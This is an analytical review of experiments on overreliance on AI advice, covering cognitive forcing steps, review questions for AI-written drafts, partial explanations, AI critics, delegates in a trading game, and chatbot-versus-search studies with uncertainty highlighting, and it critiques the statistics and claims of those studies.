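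Low scorers also accepted less wrong advice than high scorers with both kinds of design, but they were no better at finding the right ingredient. They made other mistakes instead, on 38% of the wrong-advice questions with simple explanations, compared with 16% for high scorers. A low rate of overreliance can therefore reflect careless answers as well as good judgement.

The researchers suggest that stricter forcing steps might help low scorers more and still be acceptable to them. The low scorers' ratings are consistent with this, but nobody in the experiment used a stricter step. The researchers also propose using forcing only in the cases where it is likely to improve the decision most.

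### How later papers overstate the result

Some of the overstatement began in the original paper's discussion, which states that when the AI was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least and found most difficult. People did like the no-AI condition least and find it most difficult, but they rated the forcing designs no more difficult than the simple ones.

Later descriptions go further than the experiment itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), who tested forcing steps for AI-written plans, write that people in the 2021 experiment often perceived the most effective designs as "frustrating, complex, or cumbersome". The questionnaire covered complexity, but not whether the designs were frustrating or cumbersome. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a forcing step in which people had to consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the six designs included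 this step.

Welzel and Vincent (2026) cite the experiment as evidence that interventions against overreliance often reduce "usability or user satisfaction". The usability claim is reasonable, since complexity is an aspect of usability. But the experiment included no question about satisfaction, and answers to the closest one, about wanting to use the system frequently, did not differ significantly between forcing and simple explanations.

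The Communications of the ACM news article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports Buçinca as saying that participants disliked the interventions. But participants' average willingness to use the forcing designs frequently was 3.62 out of 5, above the midpoint and well above the 3.13 for working without the AI. People can rate something slightly below an alternative without disliking it. The article also gives a checklist as an example of the interventions, but the experiment did not include one.

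The experiment found only a modest increase in perceived complexity from forcing steps, and an uncertain, probably small, loss of trust and preference. A designer who instead believes that users found these steps frustrating may rule them out.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes cognitive forcing more carefully. It limits the claimed advantage over explanations to tasks with a single decision and describes the effects as dependent on context. As a counterexample, it cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

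## Review questions and partial explanations for AI-produced work (2025–2026)

While people in the meal experiments judged one recommendation at a time, Ghosh and colleagues studied how people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and then a full draft. They added questions that people had to answer before giving feedback, and concluded that the questions that best reduced overreliance were not the ones people found most helpful. Their tests don't support this conclusion, because no two versions of the review differed significantly in both overreliance and rated helpfulness.

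### Reviewing a report about an app

The researchers recruited 214 people through Prolific, an online research platform, in July and August 2025. Everyone reviewed the same five plans and drafts, which GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the drafts because each draft followed its plan.

In one task, participants had to write a product team a report on user reviews of a productivity app. Many users complained that their notes did not sync or that reminders vanished. Of the 27 reviews printed in the paper, 18 contain a complaint. Yet step 5 of the AI's plan was to emphasise the positives, and the draft described a largely positive experience with minor problems in a small number of reviews.

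After reading the plan and draft, participants rated how ready they were to use. The next step depended on the group:

| Group | People | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumption questions | 45 | Opened at least one step of the plan and chose or wrote the assumption behind it |
| What-if questions | 50 | Picked the most critical step and wrote what would happen if it failed or changed |
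| Both | 59 | Answered the assumption questions, then the what-if questions |

For step 5, the assumption question offered two options: that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence, which matters most, or that a balanced view is more persuasive. People could also write their own answer, and no answer counted as wrong. Everyone then rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback on it, knowing that good feedback could earn a bonus.

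The researchers used this feedback to measure reliance. They counted failing to identify the planted error as overreliance and rejecting one of the two error-free drafts as underreliance.

This measure does not count any other faults that participants find. In another task, the AI summarised the minutes of a city council meeting, and the planted error was that the plan left out follow-up actions. The draft also included a claim that a vote was unanimous, which is not in the minutes. Someone who noticed only this second error would have been counted as relying too much on the AI, even though they had checked the draft against its source.

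### Assumption questions did better than what-if questions

Overreliance was lowest with assumption questions and highest with what-if questions, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008). Based on a rough calculation from the test result, the difference was 15 to 19 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or nearly universal. Accuracy across all five tasks was also highest with assumption questions, followed by both sets of questions, no questions and what-if questions. Again, only the difference between assumption questions and what-if questions was significant (p = 0.04).

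Neither set of questions differed significantly from having no questions. The abstract's claim that assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. The two question groups may have differed because assumption questions reduced overreliance or because what-if questions increased it, perhaps by drawing people's attention to the wrong step. With 45 people answering assumption questions and 60 answering none, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

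People who answered both sets of questions came second in accuracy, and their overreliance did not differ significantly from any other group's. The abstract also suggests that combining the two sets may be ineffective or even harmful, but these results are weak evidence for that.

Assumption questions made people significantly more likely to change their readiness rating than having no questions did (p = 0.03), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for individual differences and repeated answers. They also counted changes in either direction, so someone who became more confident in a flawed draft counted the same as someone who became less confident.

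### The assumption questions may have given hints

Ghosh and colleagues think assumption questions worked better because of the type of thinking they prompted. These questions were meant to make people analyse the argument behind the plan, while what-if questions were meant to make them test hypotheses about what would happen if the plan changed.

But the assumption questions also contained more information than the what-if questions. GPT-4o wrote separate options for each step of each plan, whereas the what-if questions used the same template every time. In the app task, the options for step 5 contrasted highlighting positives with giving a balanced view, which comes close to stating the error. In the council task, the planted error was the lack of action items, and one option was that action items were not the focus for executives. People had to open only one step, so some may have missed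 these options, but on average they opened more than one.

The researchers later surveyed people about how the questions had influenced their thinking and classified the replies, which also fit poorly with the researchers' explanation. People who had answered assumption questions most often described testing hypotheses, and people who had answered what-if questions most often described analysing arguments. The researchers had intended the reverse, though the difference was not significant.

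So the experiment does not establish that analysing arguments is a better way to review a plan than testing hypotheses. A fairer comparison would tailor both kinds of question to each step and ensure that neither revealed the error. But if a language model can write questions that point to likely faults in its own plan, designers may still be able to use them to help people, even if the questions don't prompt a particular way of thinking.

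### A statistical model reverses the ranking

The main tests treated every answer as if it came from a different person. This makes differences look more certain than they are, because someone who misses one error may be more likely to miss the next. If each person's three answers were correlated at 0.3, the p-value for overreliance would rise from 0.008 to about 0.07.

The researchers also fitted a model of accuracy that accounted for repeated answers, differences between tasks and people's answers to an earlier questionnaire. This should have been the more reliable analysis, but it ranks the groups in exactly the opposite order:

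| Group | Rank on raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy, as published | Adjusted accuracy if the model predicted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption questions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if questions | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The paper describes these adjusted results as consistent with the raw ones, but they are not if the labels are right. The most likely explanation is that the researchers accidentally coded the outcome in reverse, so the model predicted mistakes instead of correct judgements. The last column shows what the adjusted figures would be in that case.

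The results for the tasks also point to reversed coding. People were less accurate in the raw figures when a draft contained a planted error, but more accurate in the model. In the appendix, the researchers report that the group given assumption questions had the lowest accuracy, but soon afterwards they interpret the model as showing that these questions made people less likely to misjudge whether a draft contained an error. Reversed coding is an inference, and the researchers would need to check their data to confirm it.

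If the coding was reversed, the model might provide the missing evidence that assumption questions are better than no questions, since it gives p = 0.002 for that comparison. But the appendix also gives p = 0.33 for the same comparison after correcting for multiple comparisons. Four groups make six possible pairs, so a standard correction should raise 0.002 to no more than about 0.012. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the comparison that matters most to a designer remains unsettled.

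### People rated the combined questions most helpful

After each task, people rated how helpful the questions had been for giving feedback, and how mentally demanding the questions were. The group with no questions could not answer either item. These are the results for overreliance and for both ratings:

| Comparison | Overreliance | Helpfulness | Mental demand of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
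| Assumption against what-if | Lower with assumption | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Assumption against both | No significant difference | Higher with both | Higher with both |
| What-if against both | No significant difference | Higher with both | No significant difference |

According to the abstract, users found what-if questions more helpful, in contrast to the result for overreliance. But users did not rate what-if questions significantly more helpful than assumption questions; the significant advantage was for the combined questions. The paper's conclusion also associates what-if questions with a higher cognitive load, but users did not rate them significantly more demanding than assumption questions.

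Preference and performance may still diverge when assumption questions are compared with the combined questions. People found the combination more helpful but were slightly less accurate with it, though the accuracy difference could easily be due to chance. The tests of helpfulness also treated each person's five ratings as if they came from five people. If those ratings had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when the same person rates similar questions, even the clearest difference in helpfulness would be only borderline significant.

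People found the combined questions more demanding than assumption questions alone, but also more helpful, so the results do not suggest that they disliked being made to think. They may have taken the extra effort as a sign that the questions were helping, or found more to use in two sets of questions than in one. Finding questions helpful is also different from preferring them, since someone can find questions helpful and still not want to answer them every day.

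Overall workload, the average of ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and success, did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). This is compatible with the researchers' claim that assumption questions did not increase workload. However, they do not mention in the paper whether they reversed the success item before averaging. If they didn't, feeling successful would have counted as extra workload.

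The final survey asked whether people would want similar questions in AI tools at work. This was the closest the online experiment came to measuring preference, but the paper does not report the answers. People also rated how much the review had encouraged critical thinking. The group without questions gave the lowest ratings, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.61).

### Interviewees mostly wanted some questions

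The researchers also interviewed 12 other people, who thought aloud while trying versions with assumption questions, what-if questions and no questions. Six preferred assumption questions, four preferred what-if questions, and one preferred no questions. Seven called the version without questions the least useful.

When asked which version they would keep for everyday work, five people chose assumption questions, three chose what-if questions, two wanted both and two wanted neither. One person found that the assumption questions made the review more structured but still wanted no questions in everyday tools. What people say helped them in a study may therefore differ from what they say they would tolerate at work.

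These preferences do not fit a performance–preference dissociation, because assumption questions were the most popular in the interviews and led to the least overreliance online. But a six-to-four split is too close to show a real preference. The interviewees also reviewed the same two drafts three times, so they already knew the material by the later versions. Thinking aloud may also have affected their views, as the researchers suspected in the 2020 experiment on the fat content of meals. Someone who is already explaining each judgement to an interviewer may find another question less disruptive.

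### Full explanations worked better than partial ones

Designers can also make people think by leaving out part of an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Each person received an AI suggestion with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

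People relied on wrong suggestions most when they had no explanation. Partial explanations reduced this overreliance significantly, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from the explanations.

An invented example shows why a full explanation might help. Suppose the AI recommends a route with links of 4 and 7, but another route has links of 5 and 4. If the explanation lists all four lengths, the user can quickly see that the recommended route is longer, at 11 against 9. If it lists only the first link of each route, the AI's choice looks better until the user finds the other two lengths. Finding them takes extra work and gives the user only what the full explanation would have provided.

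*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), offers a way to understand this result. They argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with the task against the benefits, so overreliance depends partly on how hard the AI's answer is to check. A good explanation can make checking easier. Cognitive forcing functions also change this trade-off, but by requiring people to put in effort.

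Partial explanations prevented overreliance less well than full ones, even though they demand more effort, which suggests that being able to check the answer matters more than effort. This may also help explain why explanations shown immediately did so little to prevent overreliance when Buçinca and colleagues asked people to swap ingredients. People can add up the lengths of two routes to check which is shorter, but a list of the ingredients the AI recognised does not show them which one it missed.

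De Jong and colleagues suggest using partial explanations where overreliance is especially dangerous, such as in medical diagnosis. But given their results, a designer who can provide a full explanation should prefer it in such cases. Partial explanations make more sense when a full one is unavailable or too long to read. Ghosh and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that withholding part of an explanation can reduce overreliance, but don't mention that full explanations reduced it more. Neither finding shows how well partial or full explanations would work for doctors, whose cases are often much harder to check than a short route or a spelling mistake.

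The abstract by de Jong and colleagues reports no ratings of trust, preference or effort, so its results are not evidence for a performance–preference dissociation. There is also no obvious reason to expect one between full and partial explanations. Full explanations led to less overreliance and probably left people with less work, so people may well prefer them too.

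## The AI as critic, evidence source, coach or delegate

With waiting periods and review questions, the AI still recommends an answer or produces a draft. Other researchers have built AI systems that instead criticise the user's answer, set out evidence, comment on a draft or act on the user's behalf. People disliked an AI that always argued against them, but they rated some other roles about as well as ordinary advice. In a trading game, groups earned the most with the role that required the least of users, but most people chose a different one.

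### A devil's advocate that always disagrees

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Everyone had to choose a category before seeing what the AI offered, and could then change their answer. This forcing step was the same for all groups, while the AI's role varied.

The recommender named the most likely category and highlighted words for and against it. The analyser highlighted words for and against every category and marked two as likely, without recommending either. The devil's advocate highlighted only words against the user's choice and marked an alternative to consider. It did this even when the AI's own prediction matched the user's.

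Some people used an AI that was correct on 90% of the items and others used one that was correct on 65%, and the researchers told them which one they had. In pilot tests, people were correct about 80% of the time.

| | AI right on 90% | AI right on 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Higher with the recommender than with either other role | Higher with the analyser than with the devil's advocate |
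| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | Higher with the recommender than with either other role |
| Underreliance | Lower with the recommender than with either other role | Higher with the devil's advocate |
| Satisfaction and trust | Lower with the devil's advocate | Highest with the analyser |
| Complexity | Higher with the devil's advocate than with the analyser | No difference reported |
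| Willingness to keep using it | Low with the devil's advocate | Highest with the analyser, low with the devil's advocate |

The researchers conclude that the devil's advocate consistently reduced overreliance, but with the more accurate AI they report a significant reduction only compared with the analyser. The more accurate AI was wrong on two of the 20 items, so each person had only two chances to overrely on it, and each group had just over 20 people.

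The researchers also defined underreliance in an unusual way, as any wrong final answer on an item where the AI's own prediction was right. For example, someone might correctly choose politics, which was also the AI's hidden prediction, and then be persuaded by the highlighted objections to switch to business. That person would count as underrelying on the AI, although they changed their answer because of it.

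Ma and colleagues suggest that people dislike the devil's advocate because they prefer affirmation to being questioned, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that most of the criticism was misplaced. If people started out right about 80% of the time, the devil's advocate argued against a correct answer on about 16 of the 20 items. People could reasonably find that unhelpful without feeling offended. Sorting news is fairly impersonal, so these ratings may not carry over to chatbots instructed to challenge a user's views.

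With the more accurate AI, people overrelied less with the devil's advocate than with the analyser, but they trusted the devil's advocate less and were less satisfied with it. Ratings matched overall accuracy more closely. The recommender had the highest accuracy with the more accurate AI, and people rated it well. The analyser had the highest accuracy and the best ratings with the weaker AI, though its accuracy was not significantly higher than the recommender's.

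### Discussion partners and group facilitators

An AI can also discuss its disagreements with the user. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024), 153 people decided whether to admit applicants to a graduate programme. One group worked alone. Another decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation. The third group estimated how much each part of an application, such as the grade average, raised or lowered the chance of admission. They then compared their estimates with the AI's and discussed the differences with it in a chat.

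The AI could change its mind during the chat. If A is its estimate, H the user's estimate, U the AI's uncertainty and S the strength of the user's argument as scored by a language model, the new estimate is

((1 − U) × A + S × H) / ((1 − U) + S).

For example, suppose the AI estimates that the grades add 13 percentage points and the user thinks they subtract 5. With U at 0.2 and S at 0.8, the two views get equal weight, so the AI's estimate falls to their average, 4 points.

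| | Recommendation and explanation | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 52% | 60% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 47% |
| Underreliance | 29% | 32% (not significant) |
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

This is a clear gap between performance and trust. But the researchers deliberately picked hard cases on which the AI was right only about half the time, no better than chance. People who trusted the AI less judged it more accurately, and 21 of the 48 people in the discussion group said that talking to it helped them identify its problems.

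There is less evidence that people disliked the discussion. Ratings of helpfulness, effort and complexity did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary recommendation, and 43 of the 48 thought the discussion had helped them make better-informed decisions. Satisfaction was significantly lower only than among people who had no AI. The paper nevertheless describes a trade-off between deliberate thinking and user experience. The clearest drawback was that each decision took about seven times as long. Each person also judged only four applicants, so the results may not hold for someone who has to judge a hundred.

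An AI can also avoid pointless criticism by criticising only when a group seems to be agreeing too quickly. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates in a text chat. Each member knew some facts that neither the others nor the AI had, so the members had to pool what they knew. The AI could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue for an alternative. After each new message, a language model scored each intervention's likely usefulness from 0 to 100, and the AI stepped in only if the highest score was above 70.

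Without the AI, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33%). With it, they did so in 26 of 46 groups (57%), whether it wrote to each member privately or to everyone at once. Some of this gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement, because groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, and a group in which only two members chose correctly counted as wrong.

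Workload and ratings of the discussion did not differ significantly between groups with and without the AI. People rated the shared version significantly better than the private one on seven of eight questions, and some users of the private version disliked that their teammates received different messages. Choosing the shared version because of these ratings would not reduce accuracy. Most participants saw a devil's-advocate message, so occasional criticism did not noticeably spoil the experience, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the criticism from that of the summaries and prompts.

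### Evidence without a recommendation

Tim Miller has proposed that AI aids supply evidence for and against each option, without necessarily recommending one. This should keep people from relying on the AI too much or too little, and leave them in control. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about six of the houses.

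For each feature of a house, the AI calculated a weight of evidence:

weight = log (probability of the feature in this price range / probability of the feature in the other ranges).

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a good kitchen, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, which is used as the weight, is positive, so a good kitchen supports a high price. For a poor kitchen, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or 0.5, so the weight is negative. The AI adds up the weights for each of the three price ranges and, if the ranges are equally common, predicts the one with the highest total.

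One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence but not the prediction, so they did not know which price range the evidence supported. A third could see the evidence for all three price ranges but no prediction.

| | Prediction and evidence | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence for all options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
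| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Total time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score measures both accuracy and confidence. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer scores 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong. People who saw the evidence for all options did significantly better than both other groups. However, someone who was always 50% sure would score 0.25, so even this group was somewhat overconfident on these difficult houses.

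The advantage also depends on the AI's high error rate. Showing the evidence for all options instead of a prediction reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and increased underreliance by about 7. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, and everyone who rejected a wrong prediction found the right answer, people would be equally accurate with either design when the AI was wrong on about 24% of houses. Below that error rate, they would do better with the prediction.

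Showing people a prediction or evidence for all options made no significant difference to their ratings of trust, sense of control, difficulty, complexity or willingness to use the aid often. This is good news for designers who worry that people will resent having no recommendation, but it does not support the idea that people feel more in control without one.

Le and colleagues think the ratings were similar because each person saw only one design and had nothing to compare it with. That may be part of the reason, but people who saw unlabelled evidence rated it significantly worse on every measure, so the questionnaire could detect a large enough difference. The low ratings also reflected a real problem with the design. Unlabelled evidence reduced overreliance as much as evidence for all options, but it more than doubled underreliance compared with the prediction and did not improve the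 Brier score. In a follow-up where 95 other people explained their answers, those with unlabelled evidence often ignored it.

Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house in the follow-up, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the correct price was high.

In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. One group had no AI, another explored evidence without a recommendation, and three received recommendations in different forms. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. People with evidence alone took 48.5 seconds per question, compared with 28.9 seconds for those with a plain recommendation.

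The two results may not conflict much. With an AI that is wrong 30% of the time, the reliance figures from the house-price experiment imply an accuracy advantage of only one or two percentage points for evidence alone. An experiment with 290 people in five groups could easily miss a difference that small.

Benk and Miller argue that equal accuracy hid a difference in the errors people made. If half the themes are real, someone who accepts 80% of the real themes and 40% of the false ones is right 70% of the time. Someone who accepts 60% of the real themes and 20% of the false ones is also right 70% of the time, but needs more evidence before saying yes. People who received recommendations needed significantly less evidence than people without an AI. People who received only evidence did not differ significantly from people without an AI.

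The researchers call this shift a hidden bias. But people without the AI were already very cautious in this task, so the recommendations may have moved them closer to a neutral standard. Whether the shift is harmful depends on the consequences of each type of error. A forensic analyst may accuse an innocent person by requiring too little evidence, or miss a culprit by requiring too much. The researchers report no ratings of preference or trust, so it is unclear from the paper whether people would accept the slower design.

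### An adviser, a coach and a delegate in a trading game

In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each colour and knew what each colour was worth to them, but not what most colours were worth to the others. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two could accept or decline. A swap benefits both traders when each values the chips they receive more than the ones they give up.

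Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, in an order that varied between groups. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could not change or stop it. On every turn, players could choose to act without the AI.

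The researchers measured welfare as the group's total gain divided by the largest gain possible. In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 54%.

| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of players who preferred it | 44% | 15% | 19% |
| Group gain, as a share of the maximum | 54% | 56% | 62% |
| Share of offers made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Average joint gain from accepted AI-assisted offers | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
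| Average joint gain from accepted manual offers | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

The remaining 21% of players wanted no AI, slightly more than wanted the delegate. The preference for the adviser over the delegate was highly significant.

The evidence that the delegate improved welfare is weaker. The abstract describes the gain as significant, but the p-value rises from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for the three comparisons with groups that had no AI. Those groups also came from the earlier study, so other differences could have affected the result. Comparing the delegate directly with the adviser would be fairer, because the same people used both. A rough calculation from the published figures gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.02 for that comparison. The delegate probably led to better results than the adviser, but another experiment would need to confirm this.

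Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter, in which people ignored the AI's good offers or changed them for the worse. Players submitted 71% of the adviser's offers unchanged. When they edited one, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37%. With the coach, only 31% changed their offer after reading the feedback.

But editing cannot explain much of the adviser's disadvantage. Adviser games had almost as many accepted AI-assisted offers as delegate games (158 and 160), and those offers were almost as valuable. Based on the number and value of accepted trades, offers that people made without the AI account for nearly nine tenths of the difference in total gains. The researchers suggest that the delegate's good offers improved the rest of the market, but acknowledge that the adviser's offers should then have done the same. Better players may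 also have chosen to act for themselves in delegate games.

Time pressure could have mattered too. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond. Players then had to read the suggestion or feedback from the adviser or coach, whereas the delegate acted immediately.

### Why people preferred the adviser

In the experiments on forcing steps, when ratings and decisions disagreed, the design that helped people catch errors took more effort to use. In the trading game, however, the delegate was the more successful design and took less effort than the adviser. It could write and submit an offer for a player, who would otherwise have to read and approve the adviser's suggestions. If players mainly wanted to avoid effort, they should have liked the delegate best.

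Zhu and colleagues think people wanted to keep control, even if it meant earning somewhat less. They also point to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms that is weaker when people can change the output. One player who preferred the adviser wrote, "I also like that I still have full control."

Control is unlikely to fully explain the preference for the adviser, because the coach left players with at least as much control and was the least popular option. The researchers write in their discussion that people who preferred the adviser overwhelmingly cited full control as their main motive. But in the appendix, where a language model sorted the written answers into categories, their most common reason was that the adviser was effective. People who chose the coach also cited effectiveness most often. Those who chose the delegate mostly mentioned ease, and those who wanted no AI mostly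 mentioned control and trust.

Many players may therefore have chosen the adviser because they believed it helped them most. They had little chance to learn otherwise, because the instructions gave no information about how well the AI played and each person tried each kind of help in only one game. Someone who wanted to earn as much as possible also had no obvious reason to choose the delegate. Its advantage over having no AI was small for an individual, at about 16% of the average player's gain. In delegate games, people who made all their own offers earned slightly more than those who used the delegate, though they may have been better players.

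The adviser may also have appealed to players as a compromise, since they could submit a ready-made move but still reject a bad one. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about everyday and work tasks and found a similar preference. In their written answers, people were often willing to let an AI do much of a task if they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People who trusted the AI more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less.

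Keeping people involved does not always worsen results. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, 2025) used an investment task to compare an AI that recommended changes with one that built on reasons the user had written down first. The recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas, but outcomes were slightly better when the AI built on the user's reasoning. A companion paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), describes those outcomes as better diversified portfolios with fewer trades. People also seemed to feel more ownership of decisions that built on their reasoning, and they tended to blame the recommending AI for disappointing results.

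Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise in which a delegate briefly shows each move, then makes it unless the user objects. They have not tested it, and they warn that people who feel they must check every move would lose much of the benefit of delegating.

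## Chatbot answers compared with web search

Players in the trading game had little chance to learn which kind of help earned them the most. People who look things up with a chatbot often have a similar problem, because a wrong answer can read just like a right one. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared a simple chatbot with an ordinary search engine. People were faster and more satisfied with the chatbot but did much worse on a question it tended to get wrong.

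### Choosing a delivery car

The researchers ran their experiments in spring 2023 and first posted them as *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). In the first experiment, 90 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers imagined running a delivery service and made five choices between two SUVs. The correct answer each time was the SUV with more cargo space for its length.

Some people used a search engine that returned links from Bing. Others used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which answered in full sentences without links and could not refer back to earlier questions.

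Everyone was given the same final choice, between the 2020 Toyota 4Runner and another car. The chatbot tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made it look smaller than the other car when it was actually roomier.

| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average number of queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
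| Right choices, first four questions | 92% | 95% (not significant) |
| Right choices, last question | 93% | 47% |
| Search experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Of the 51 people with the chatbot, 27 got wrong information on the last question, and all 27 chose the wrong car. The other 24 got correct information and chose the right car. Success therefore depended on how people had asked rather than on noticing a mistake. Most of those who sent a single query and got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while the 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate replies.

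The high satisfaction ratings are understandable. People earned a flat $4, so the chatbot halved their work for the same pay, and their ratings covered five choices, most of which had gone well. The reliability ratings are more worrying. People rated the chatbot's results as reliable as the search engine's (p = 0.91), although more than half of the chatbot's users had just received wrong information.

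The chatbot's three-point advantage on the first four questions may be due to chance. Even if it is real, people would choose better overall with the chatbot only if questions like the last one made up less than about 6% of all questions.

### Colouring the numbers the model was unsure of

In the second experiment, all 120 people used a chatbot to make three choices, and the chatbot again often made a mistake on the last one. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, such as words or parts of numbers, and assigns each piece a probability. The researchers coloured the measurements in the answers by these probabilities, red at 50% or below and green above that. They had to use an older model, GPT-3, because GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available.

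One group saw no colours, one saw only the red highlights and one saw both colours. The p-values compare each rating with the group that saw no colours:

| | No colours | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choices, last question | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Reliability, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 (p = 0.06) | 4.0 (p = 0.42) |
| Search experience, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.9 (p = 0.19) | 3.7 (p = 0.06) |

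Both increases in accuracy were statistically significant, and they came mainly from people sending follow-up queries. Among people who were shown colours and had asked the chatbot to compare the two cars directly, 15 of 31 sent a useful follow-up on the last question, and 5 of 24 did on the previous question, where the chatbot's answer was usually right. Of the 19 people who asked for a direct comparison but were not shown colours, only 2 followed up on either question.

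According to the abstract, the colours improved decisions "without affecting other outcomes". That last claim is too firm, because all four ratings were lower with colours and two of the differences were close to significant. For the group with both colours, a rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from no drop in the search experience rating to a drop of about one point. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether colouring lowers ratings.

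The set-up also favoured the colours. The researchers gave the chatbot the correct measurements for everything except the first query on the last question, so people who saw red and asked again would usually get the right figures. A company can't arrange this for its own product, since it would need to know all the answers in advance.

### Newer chatbots, colours and links

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and many chatbots can now search the web and cite their sources. More recent experiments give less reason to expect colouring to improve decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions and showed them answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could also follow links and search the web.

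One group saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty. They agreed with the AI 73% of the time, significantly more than the 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The shading did not make people significantly more accurate (65% against 66%) or change their ratings of the system.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty estimates may have been too poor to help, because language models are often overconfident. The researchers deliberately did not choose answers with good estimates. A word's probability reflects how likely the model was to write it, which can be high even when the claim is false.

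Another group saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning, with an uncertainty score for each step. These people clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people without uncertainty information. They also searched the web less and were no more accurate. People can therefore rely on a display meant to encourage caution instead of checking the answers themselves.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found clearer evidence that coloured highlights can lower ratings. In spring 2024, they showed 4,927 people in the United States answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Some people saw orange highlights on claims that conflicted with other sources, and some of them also saw green highlights on supported claims. Both groups trusted the answers less, and were less willing to share them, than people who saw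 plain text. The drop was larger for people who saw only orange highlights.

This experiment was much larger than the SUV experiment, so it could detect smaller differences in ratings. However, it did not measure whether people made better decisions. Some loss of trust was appropriate, since the orange highlights marked claims that other sources disputed.

Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Highlight All the Phrases*, so the result may depend on the design. In two experiments with 208 people in total, participants preferred and trusted answers in which every phrase was coloured to show how factual it was likely to be, and found them easier to check than plain ones.

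In *Hide or Highlight*, a study of 148 people, Do and Geyer (2025) found that removing doubtful content or making it vaguer earned more trust than highlighting it, and people thought the answers were just as good. A company that wanted the highest trust ratings might therefore hide doubtful content in its chatbot's answers. That could protect users from false claims, but it would also remove true ones that the system had wrongly marked as doubtful, and users would have no way to tell.

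Links can help people check an answer, but they can also raise trust even when people don't use them. Li and Aral found that links made people trust AI answers more, even when some were broken or invented. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots seldom looked at the references. ChatGPT's users looked most often, but they hovered over only about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction scores were still mostly above 4.

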